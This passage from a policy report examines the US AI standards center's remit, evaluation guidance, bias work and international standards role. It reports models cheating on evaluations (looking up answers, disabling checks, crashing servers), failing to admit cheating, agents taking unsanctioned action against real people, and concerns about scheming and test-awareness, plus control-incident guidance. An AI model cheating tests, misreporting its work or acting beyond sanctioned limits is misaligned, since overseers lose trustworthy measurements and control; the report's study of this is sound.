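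The center's small size is a better argument for a narrow focus. IFP puts its operating budget at about $15 million, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it seventeen tasks, by NIST's count. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. IFP drew up plans for two possible centers. In the cheaper one, staff would run core tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, and Chinese propaganda and backdoors. That is close to Lutnick's list, although IFP wants the center to do much more and concludes that Congress and the administration should provide the money.

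A narrow focus may also have helped keep the center open. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation credited its survival to bipartisan support. Nearly everyone in both parties opposes chemical weapons, while work on AI's wider social effects would probably divide them more. Carson did not link the support to the charter's wording; that is an inference from his remark.

The main counterargument is that some risks become demonstrable only when it is late to do anything about them. Apollo Research, an organization that studies scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), made a version of this argument in a comment to NIST on the security of AI agents. Apollo warned that agents could pose threats that ordinary software does not, potentially leading to loss of control. It asked for faster work on tests for scheming and on evaluation awareness, which is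 a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, so its testers will not have demonstrated the risk it poses. Apollo would benefit from more interest in its field, but that does not make the argument less valid.

Events in cybersecurity partly support the argument about lateness. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The government had received more than a year of warnings, according to IFP, yet the White House still had to set up a task force in a hurry, and weeks after the release, the agency that defends critical infrastructure had no access to Mythos. But cybersecurity comes first among Lutnick's examples, so naming a risk in the charter evidently did not make the government ready for it. Adding loss of control to the list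 might not achieve much without money and access.

One possible argument for the narrow focus, that scheming and loss of control are still speculative, was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave hacking challenges to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and looked for cheating. "Every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat," it reported, according to CyberScoop, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. These results come from a test, so they meet the looser reading of "demonstrable".

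Then, in August, Britain's AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the institute changed its test procedures and spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape", because harm could come from agents that nobody was deliberately misusing. The incident also meets the stricter reading, at least for loss of control in a modest sense. It falls far short of a system that people cannot shut down, which remains a forecast.

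### How the center has read its remit

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 guidance post by Hamin and Edelman, reports what the center found when it used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests. The post defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluator wants to measure and how the test works, so that the model solves the task but the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. It distinguishes between finding the answer somewhere it should not have been available and fooling the automatic grader.

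| Test | How models cheated | Share of records (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | Looked up or installed a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version): exploiting known software flaws | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

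The percentages count only records in which cheating produced a successful solution. Most are small, but 4.8% of a 40-task test would be about two tasks, and a single task separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the best comparison model in the institute's 2024 cyber test. Models also cheat on tests outside the center. NIST's *1. Background*, which accompanies the post, cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

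Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators read through the records, close loopholes, tell the model the rules, and agree on which tools each test allows. The center's staff chose not to examine whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule, and NIST calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions "a separate and important issue". The British testers, by contrast, asked the models whether they had cheated. The American definition of cheating also covers only models that *solve* a task, so it excludes a model that fails on purpose to hide what it can do, although this would spoil the measurement just as badly.

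On 24 November 2026 the center published its newest guidance, a draft on uplift titled *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801). NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the center has written in place of "AI" since its second renaming, even for ordinary commercial systems.) The draft's title does not limit the practices to weapons or hacking, and the center already uses "uplift" for gains in productivity as well as for help with harmful tasks. Evaluators can study both with the same basic design, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. By choosing uplift, the center has stayed within the charter, but it has also taken on the hardest part of demonstrating a misuse risk, when it could have kept to benchmarks, which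 are easier to run.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the clearest evidence of a broad reading. The center, which is part of NIST, wrote it in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

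The agencies count an agent's actions as instructed, and look for the cause elsewhere, if an outsider hijacks the agent with planted text or someone has deliberately built in a backdoor. "Uninstructed" therefore covers harm without a human attacker, which Lutnick's three examples do not suggest. An agent could cause such harm without hacking anything, for example by moving physical equipment, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

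The guidance lists ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under the guidance, developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between agents so that they cannot coordinate without permission, and block any way for an agent to copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should be able to stop an agent quickly, check that containment works before they restart it, and notify the government. The practices are voluntary, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the closed environments where developers test models.

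This guidance addresses loss of human control without using the term. As with cheating, the center's staff avoided the question of the model's intent. An action counts because the operator did not ask for it, regardless of why the model took it, so a company can follow the practices without accepting any theory about scheming.

The timing gives critics of the narrow focus some support, since the practices appeared about ten weeks after the British disclosure. But NIST was already discussing the problem before the British institute went public. In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its report on the event, summarized in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

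The center seems to have read its remit more broadly in its guidance than in its testing program, judging by its public description of that program. The "demonstrable risks" sentence applies to evaluations, not guidelines, so the staff could write guidance about control incidents without stretching it. The careers page, last updated in September 2026, lists evaluation teams for cyber and for chemistry and biology but none for loss of control. The Agent Security team comes closest because it assesses reward hacking, which means earning a high score in unintended ways. The page does not mention AI-driven AI research, but the Frontier Assessment team's work could include it, since that team studies general capabilities and their consequences for national security.

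## What happened to the work on bias, discrimination and harmful content?

NIST removed fairness and the labeling of AI-generated content from its agreements with outside researchers in March 2025, almost three months before Lutnick announced the institute's new name. But most of NIST's work on these subjects had never been part of the institute, and some of it continues elsewhere in the agency.

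### The institute's share

NIST's main document on AI risk, including bias, is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is older than the institute. According to the framework, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory led the work on it. The framework names seven qualities of a trustworthy AI system, the last of which is fairness, with harmful bias under control. NIST warned in the executive summary, which was still on its website in August 2026, that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities".

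In April 2024 NIST asked for comments on four drafts that it had written under Executive Order 14110. Two of them dealt with harmful content. One of these two was a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework that focused on generative AI. According to Biometric Update, it covered 13 risks, including hate speech, and more than 400 actions that developers could take to address them.

The other draft, NIST AI 100-4, surveyed ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has produced or altered. A generator can add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. A file can also carry a provenance record of where it came from and who edited it. If a file has neither, a detector can only estimate whether AI made it. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* explains that Biden had ordered the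 Secretary of Commerce to report to the White House on such methods, and that NIST's public working group on generative AI supported the assignment.

The institute had a smaller part in this work. The Commerce Department had asked it to help find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and the institute's draft guidance on misuse covered child sexual abuse material. But neither of its two published joint evaluations measured discrimination.

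The AI Safety Institute's clearest link to fairness research was its consortium of outside organizations. The consortium's original agreement encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs, according to Smith (2025). NIST later rewrote that agreement.

### The March 2025 agreements

Each member of the consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had issued a new version. Its article, reprinted as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, describes four changes:

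- NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.
- It deleted the development of tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance", along with the labeling of synthetic content.
- It added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".
- It asked one working group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

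The deletions are documented, although the public evidence for them comes mainly from a single news report. NIST's later publications are consistent with that report. The list of skills NIST asks of new members, as updated in October 2026, includes governance, security vulnerabilities, economic analysis and psychometrics, but none of the three deleted terms.

Removing the provenance tools from the agreement was more serious than removing fairness from the list of skills, because it eliminated a piece of work. The list describes what a member might bring, and a university could still join for its expertise in measurement and study fairness. WIRED was unsure whether the new wording would much affect most of the researchers' work.

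One researcher who had worked with the institute asked WIRED, "What does it even mean for humans to flourish?" The phrase "human flourishing" came from party politics. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National (2026), accused Biden's order of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on AI and promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Trump used the phrase in Executive Order 14179, alongside economic competitiveness and a demand for AI free of ideological bias, and NIST then put all three into a research contract. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, contrasted this with the agency's long-guarded reputation as apolitical.

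Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit working with the institute, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". Dozens of NIST employees had already lost their jobs. The White House did not immediately respond to WIRED, and nobody has established who drafted the new text.

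### An instruction that NIST has been slow to carry out

Lutnick did not mention bias, discrimination or abusive content in the June charter. That omission is much weaker evidence than the March deletions, because he also left out many things that he did not end.

A month later, in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House explicitly told NIST to remove all mention of misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the Risk Management Framework. The framework is a document of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the instruction would have applied even if the institute had kept its name and its old mission.

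NIST could follow this instruction exactly and still keep much of the framework's treatment of bias. The three topics do not include discrimination or harmful bias, and a lender's model that wrongly rejects qualified applicants from one group is faulty under any policy on diversity. But an editor who read "DEI" broadly might also cut the passages on "inequitable" outcomes and "equitable" technology. Climate change raises a similar but smaller question, because NIST lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and someone will have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change.

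The revision was still unfinished more than a year later. In March 2026 NIST told its outside advisory committee that a revised framework was coming, and in August its website still described the new version as "in progress". The 2023 text remained online, with its passages on fairness intact. NIST has also continued to build on the framework, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

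### The consortium's new agenda

On 29 May 2026 NIST (2026) announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that the AI Safety Institute Consortium was now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It also revised the consortium's research scope and invited new members. It cited as its authority a 2020 law on AI research, Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan, which had called for the consortium to create measurement methods that promote AI development. FedScoop described the new agenda as continuing the trend away from safety.

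The original notice, which GovForum excerpts, promised research on "safer, more trustworthy AI systems". The comparison below shows that wording and the earlier agreement, as Smith and WIRED describe it, alongside the two rewritten versions.

| Subject | Before March 2025 | March 2025 agreement | 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, responsibility and fairness as members' skills | Listed | Deleted | Still absent |
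| Authenticating digital content | Included | Deleted | Listed as a focus area |
| Bias | Identifying bias and discrimination in model outputs | Reducing "ideological bias" | "Bias effects" in models used for intelligence analysis |
| Stated aim | "Safer, more trustworthy AI systems" | "Human flourishing and economic competitiveness" | "Innovative and secure development and use of AI" |

The second row shows that at least one subject NIST removed in 2025 was back fourteen months later. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among the notice's focus areas, together with health care, law enforcement and privacy engineering.

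Work on bias also resumed, but for a different purpose. One of the six new task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL. It will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. In its announcement, NIST gave the group's goal as "confident, effective use of large language models for intelligence analysis". This work would protect analysts who might rely on a slanted summary. The same methods might incidentally help people whom hiring programs have unfairly rejected.

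Another group will help build tools for ARIA, a NIST program that assesses the risks and impacts of AI, and a third will restart the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, written in July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that much of the consortium had been idle. If so, any pause in its fairness research may have been part of a wider pause in the consortium's work.

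It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the earlier research survived. NIST promised in May that the consortium would continue "some" of its previous work, and in July it said "much". It gives the complete list of activities only to members. Under the amended agreement, members may describe the consortium publicly only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and they must send any op-ed to the agency for clearance. The paragraph includes a warning that NIST does not endorse products, so the rule is probably meant partly to stop companies from advertising their membership. But it would also keep a member from announcing that its fairness project had ended.

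### What continued elsewhere in NIST

The Information Technology Laboratory continued to do considerable related testing. In the March 2026 presentation, NIST described its GenAI program, which evaluates generative AI in text, images, video, code and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures of people). ARIA was also continuing, with the stated aim of helping organizations judge the positive or negative effects of the systems they use.

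The White House did support one part of this work in the Action Plan, asking NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. NIST planned to consult the Secret Service's forensic experts and to release a first kit of tools, data and test problems in September 2026. NIST wanted examiners to assess suspected deepfakes consistently, with tools reliable enough to use in court.

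The administration wanted the word "misinformation" out of NIST's main framework, but it was willing to expand research on forged evidence. A fake video can be both, and much of the technical work on the two problems is the same. A forensic examiner would use a detector to check one file in one case, while a social media company could run the same detector on everything its users post.

The center's own testing does not appear to cover discrimination or abusive images. NIST's March overview covers general capabilities, national security, Chinese models and the security of agents. The institute's published tests had not covered discrimination either, so its absence now is not a cancellation. The draft guidance on misuse, which covers abuse images, is unfinished but has not been withdrawn. These subjects seem to have low priority at the center, but no public order has ended work on them.

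### Was it censorship?

Lutnick gave no examples of the "censorship" he complained about, but there is a serious argument behind the complaint. Companies often follow NIST's voluntary advice. If a federal agency lists hate speech or misinformation as a risk and suggests hundreds of countermeasures, a cautious company will filter more of its model's output. Americans disagree about what belongs in either category, and much of it is lawful speech, so the government could discourage speech that it has no power to ban.

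Critics of the AI companies could also point to models whose answers seemed to favor one side's politics. Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting drive while running a rival AI company, often cited a Google model that debated whether misgendering someone would be wrong even if it prevented a nuclear apocalypse. WIRED recounts the episode but reports no connection between it and any NIST guideline. Nobody in the administration has publicly traced a particular act of censorship to the institute.

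The new agreement is also hard to reconcile with the argument that officials should not judge the politics of a model's answers, because it asks researchers to reduce "ideological bias", which requires that judgment. Ideological bias is still a legitimate research subject. WIRED mentions a 2021 study that found Twitter's algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views, so a system can lean either way, and researchers can measure it. They might ask a model for matching essays praising politicians from each party and count the refusals. But someone still has to decide which requests match, and the center faces the same difficulty when it tests Chinese models for state narratives.

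### Is discrimination measurable?

Smith disagrees with the administration, arguing that bias in AI is a matter of science, and she called NIST's deletions short-sighted. An anonymous researcher at an organization working with the institute warned WIRED that algorithms that discriminate by income or other demographics might go unchecked and harm ordinary users. NIST's face recognition tests support Smith's claim, since they already compare accuracy across demographic groups, and error rates can be demonstrated as well as scores on a hacking test can.

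It is difficult to decide afterwards which differences are unfair. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and that two groups have 100 applicants each. In the first group, 50 would default, and in the second, 20 would. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who would default and 20% of those who would repay.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
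| Would default, and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, but flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 50% |

The model is fair in the sense that a reliable borrower has the same chance of a wrongful flag in either group, but unfair in the sense that half the flags in the second group are wrong, compared with a fifth in the first. In general, if a share *p* of a group would default, and the model flags a share *T* of those people and a share *F* of the rest, then the share of its flags that are correct is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). This share depends on *p*, so if the groups default at different rates and the model makes some wrongful flags, equal error rates will make its flags less reliable in one group than in the other. The bank can adjust the model to make the flags equally reliable, but then the error rates will differ.

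Lutnick's remark that safety is a matter of opinion therefore has some merit here, because the bank cannot decide by measurement which standard to prefer. But every number in the example is a fact about the model, and NIST could publish both sets and leave the choice to lawmakers, courts or the bank. His argument hardly applies to child sexual abuse material, which people of every political view want to stop.

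The critics' forecasts went further than their evidence. The anonymous researcher predicted in WIRED that AI would be "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly", but based this on changes to a voluntary research agreement. Laws against discrimination did not depend on the consortium. The more modest worry is that regulators, buyers and courts need good tests to apply those laws, and fewer people may now be developing those tests with NIST.

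### The case for giving it up

Some people who care mostly about catastrophic risks may have accepted the loss of the fairness work because it made the institute more likely to survive. Few people object to testing whether AI helps with chemical weapons, but a body that also judges hate speech will make enemies whenever the government changes hands. Britain openly dropped this work from its own institute's focus when it renamed it. Biderman's remark about continuing to exist describes the same trade-off, although she did not say she approved of it.

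WIRED's anonymous source despised the bargain, accusing many AI researchers of cozying up to Republicans to keep a seat in discussions of AI safety and predicting that their new allies would turn on them. A practical objection is that giving up fairness did not protect the term "safety". Vice President Vance had told the Paris summit that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and NIST deleted "AI safety" from the agreement at the same time as "AI fairness". Less than three months later, the institute lost the word from its name, but it kept its model-testing work and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is impossible to know whether the March rewrite helped to save them without an account from the people who made the decision.

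## What have the duties to promote American standards and resist foreign regulation meant in practice?

The last duty Lutnick's charter gives the center is to help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The center has done a fair amount on standards, though most of the results are drafts, consultations and voluntary guidance. There appears to be no public record of the center itself opposing a particular foreign rule.

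### How countries agree on a standard

Many formal international standards for AI come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each participating country has one vote. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, casts the US vote. NIST and the center have no vote, but their staff can help work out the US position alongside employees of technology companies.

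A standard goes through four main steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national body suggests a standard. Enough of the participating countries must agree to the project, and several must promise to supply experts.
2. **Drafting.** The experts write the text in a working group, often starting from a draft that the proposer brought along.
3. **Comments.** National bodies send in objections, and the committee revises the text until it has broad agreement.
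4. **Vote.** The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

The second condition in the last step can block a draft that most countries support. If 36 participating countries vote, 26 for and 10 against, the draft fails despite 72% support, because ten is more than a quarter of 36. No country can dominate such a vote alone, but it can have more influence earlier if it brings a good first draft and sends enough experts to defend it through years of meetings.

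China is working hard at those earlier steps. In November 2026 an official of its market regulator said China was leading the drafting of 29 foundational AI standards at ISO and IEC and coordinating 49 more for particular industries, according to 付 (2026), *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a report in *Science and Technology Daily*. These are the government's own figures, and a country leading a project still needs other countries' votes.

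### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary, but a government can write a law that refers to one. The European Union's AI Act does this with "harmonised standards". The act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law, so most companies will probably choose the standard.

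The United States has no vote in CEN or CENELEC. But those bodies can adopt an ISO or IEC text as their own, so a standard that Americans helped write could end up supporting a European law. China says it has already had some success of this kind. The vice-president of a Chinese standards institute said at the same November press conference that EU bodies were using ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data-quality standard China had led, as an important technical reference for judging compliance. He did not name the bodies, at least in Fu's account, and a technical reference may fall well short of a harmonised standard.

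The practical reason to want "dominance" in standards is to spare American developers extra testing. If European regulators accept a standard that prescribes the tests American developers already run, the developers can reuse their results. If the standard prescribes different tests, they must pay for a second set, while a competitor whose engineers wrote the standard doesn't have to change anything.

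Voluntary guidance can also become a de facto requirement within the United States. In a note on the center's work on AI agents, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to get involved before the resulting standards "influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions". Law firms can gain business from such warnings, but a bank examiner who needs a benchmark for good practice is likely to use one that NIST has published.

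The White House claims on its site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". If standards do follow market share, the center's drafting matters less than American companies' sales. This is plausible for the protocols software uses to communicate, since developers tend to adopt whatever their customers already have, but less plausible for tests that need a regulator's acceptance, because the regulator can refuse the market leader's version.

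### What the center and NIST have produced

NIST has a pilot project that aims to give standards bodies better first drafts. It develops these "zero drafts" with public comment and plans to submit them to the bodies. By March 2026 it had released outlines of two, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models, but not yet the full drafts.

The center's own main effort is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched on 17 February 2026. Agents can send email, write code and shop for their users, but they have to deal with other companies' systems to do so. Suppose an agent tries to buy a plane ticket. The airline needs to know whose agent it is (authentication) and whether that person allowed it to spend the money (authorization). If every airline and every AI company solves this in its own way, the agent will work on some sites and fail on others. NIST's *Announcing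 the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned of a "fragmented ecosystem" and set out three pillars:

- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can build on. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST works with developers to remove barriers between agents' communication protocols. The National Science Foundation funds open-source projects in this area, as NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains.
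- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity and develops ways to test their security.

The center shares this work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which wrote the initiative's concept paper on agent identity. The charter's language has also spread to the laboratory, which lists positioning the country "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" among its goals.

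The initiative was an announcement, and its early milestones were deadlines for comments. The table shows what the initiative and the center's related work on evaluations had produced by early December 2026.

| Subject | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent security | Comments due 9 March 2026 | Request for information; about 400 responses |
| Automated benchmark tests (NIST AI 800-2) | Comments due 31 March 2026 | Draft guideline |
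| Statistical models for evaluations (NIST AI 800-3) | By March 2026 | Published report |
| Monitoring AI after deployment (NIST AI 800-4) | By March 2026 | Published report |
| Agent identity | Comments due 2 April 2026 | Concept paper, then a blog series |
| Incidents involving highly capable agents | October 2026 | Published voluntary guidance |
| Uplift studies (NIST SP 2400-801) | 24 November 2026 | Draft guideline |

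No standards body, such as ISO or IEC, has approved any of these as a standard. The identity work had reached its second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by 27 October. That is slow compared with the products, which companies update every few months, but a formal standard commonly takes about three years, so it would be unreasonable to expect one from an initiative less than a year old.

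NIST staff acknowledge the delay. In GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems when agents arrived. The center has asked people in health care, finance and education what keeps them from using agents. Stevie Bergman, the center's head of applied systems, told the same audience that pilots and evaluations in those fields would lead to papers and guidelines. This work is useful to American companies that sell agents, but it will not by itself win votes on standards at ISO.

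The White House may also give industry a larger role. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that six leading developers are working with a new government task force, and that the director of national intelligence may let them set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such an organization could adopt the center's guidelines as its rules, which would give them more force than they have now, or it could write its own and leave the center with less to do.

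### The international network

The center has had its clearest influence abroad through the network of AI safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The United States was its first chair.

The network continued its joint work after Lutnick renamed its American member. In July 2025 it published an exercise in testing AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity problems. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

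In December 2025 the center hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* links the new name to a longer-term emphasis on rigorous evaluation, but does not report who proposed the name. The United States had dropped "safety" from its institute's name six months earlier, and Britain had done so before that, so the change need not have come from American pressure.

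On 13 February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions about evaluations, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for faults, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another.

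Members did not settle whether an evaluator needs a "risk model", a theory of how what is being measured could lead to real harm. They also left open how much to publish when a detailed report might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

By July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had turned part of this agreement into a guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* builds on earlier guidance, "most notably" the center's NIST AI 800-2, and takes from it three principles for designing a test: comparability, external validity (whether the test resembles real use) and control of costs. It links to the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, so the center's ideas reached an international guide before the American text was final.

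That influence could extend further. The network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The code is voluntary too, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that wants an accepted way to meet those requirements might well use a guide that the EU helped to write. Nobody appears to have shown that a company has done this yet.

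The guide covers the easier part of the field, mainly automated tests of capability. It excludes attacks on safeguards, studies of human uplift, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other publications. After the members met in Seoul in July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promised more work on agents.

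Britain now coordinates the network, but the center supplied the most important source for its first guide. Members' follow-up posts on the open questions came from Canada, the EU, France and Singapore, judging by the list in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian industry department. The center also describes its purpose differently from its partners. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and to use the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British announcement of the same agreement emphasizes building trust and shared ways to understand AI. The technical content was the same in both countries, so the advocacy has so far been more visible in the press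 releases than in the methods.

### Who has opposed foreign rules?

The loudest opposition to foreign regulation has come from elsewhere in the government. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also complained that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

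Kratsios led the delegation, which included senior officials from the State and Commerce Departments. The center contributed its agent initiative. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed the initiative among measures to help sell American AI abroad, along with new export financing and a technology branch of the Peace Corps. The administration presented a standards program partly as export promotion, but it did not report that the center had objected to any country's law.

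Kratsios's position was less absolute than his best-known line. He told his audience that America wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards", which is hard to reconcile with CAISI's charter, since it calls for dominance of such standards. The United States also signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, as Brookings notes, along with China and the EU. It had declined to join the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

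The president and the State Department have challenged particular foreign rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December the State Department barred five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. These disputes were mainly about taxes and online content, and neither action required the center's work testing AI models.

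The center may have acted even though no case is public. Officials often raise complaints about foreign rules in private, and the center could supply diplomats with technical arguments without putting its name on them. A more natural way for it to carry out the duty is to get foreign regulators to accept tests that American companies already run, which would make the regulations less of a burden without anyone having to repeal them.

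### Can an advocate be a neutral tester?

The center compares American models with foreign competitors and also works to get the American ones adopted. A foreign ministry choosing between them could reasonably wonder whether to trust the comparison. Tech Policy Press raised a similar concern soon after the renaming, pointing to a tension in the center's role as industry's contact point in the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business.

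A tester can bias a comparison between models even if every published score is accurate. Suppose an American model and a Chinese model each score 50% with default settings. The tester spends a week adjusting the prompts for the American model, which raises its score to 60%, and makes no such effort with the Chinese one. The ten-point gap comes entirely from the tester's effort. The network's guide calls for scoring every model by the same criteria, but warns that a prompt badly suited to one model tells evaluators little about what that model could do. It therefore asks evaluators who adjust their methods along the way to record each change and its effect.

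Selective publication is harder to fix. The center's agreements with American developers provide for sharing results in confidence, according to NIST's March presentation, while the AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate. There are good reasons for both. A company, for example, would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if every weakness became public. But readers who see mostly the flaws of Chinese models could get a lopsided picture even if each test was fair.

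The best reply is that NIST has combined the two roles for decades. Its stated mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement and standards, yet it has often published results that did not favor American companies. In 2000, it chose a Belgian design in an open competition for a new encryption standard, and much of the world now uses the result, the Advanced Encryption Standard. Chinese companies have repeatedly placed at or near the top of its face recognition rankings. This record is valuable to American industry, because foreign buyers would have less reason to listen to an agency that always rated its own country's products best.

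*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, goes further and treats the combination as an advantage. It proposes a new laboratory within Commerce to help the department bring together AI science, standards and exports. That makes sense for research on how to measure AI, which any seller can use, but it does less to answer the foreign ministry's question about who should do the comparing.

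NIST's reputation has suffered before because it relied on a partner with a conflicting purpose, the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that researchers soon showed could contain a hidden weakness. After press reports in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted one, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from its guidance. The center also works closely with the NSA, and its charter gives it a competing purpose of its own. Tech Policy Press has warned that recent political decisions about AI could cast doubt on NIST's neutrality, which it argues supports American leadership in technology.

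The network's use of NIST AI 800-2 shows that other governments still trust the center's methods, more than a year after Lutnick gave it the job of advocate. But anyone can check a method by reading it and trying it out. The center's results are harder to check when it is one of the few bodies with access to the model, so foreign governments would have to take more on trust.

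## What has the center tested since the renaming, and what did it find?

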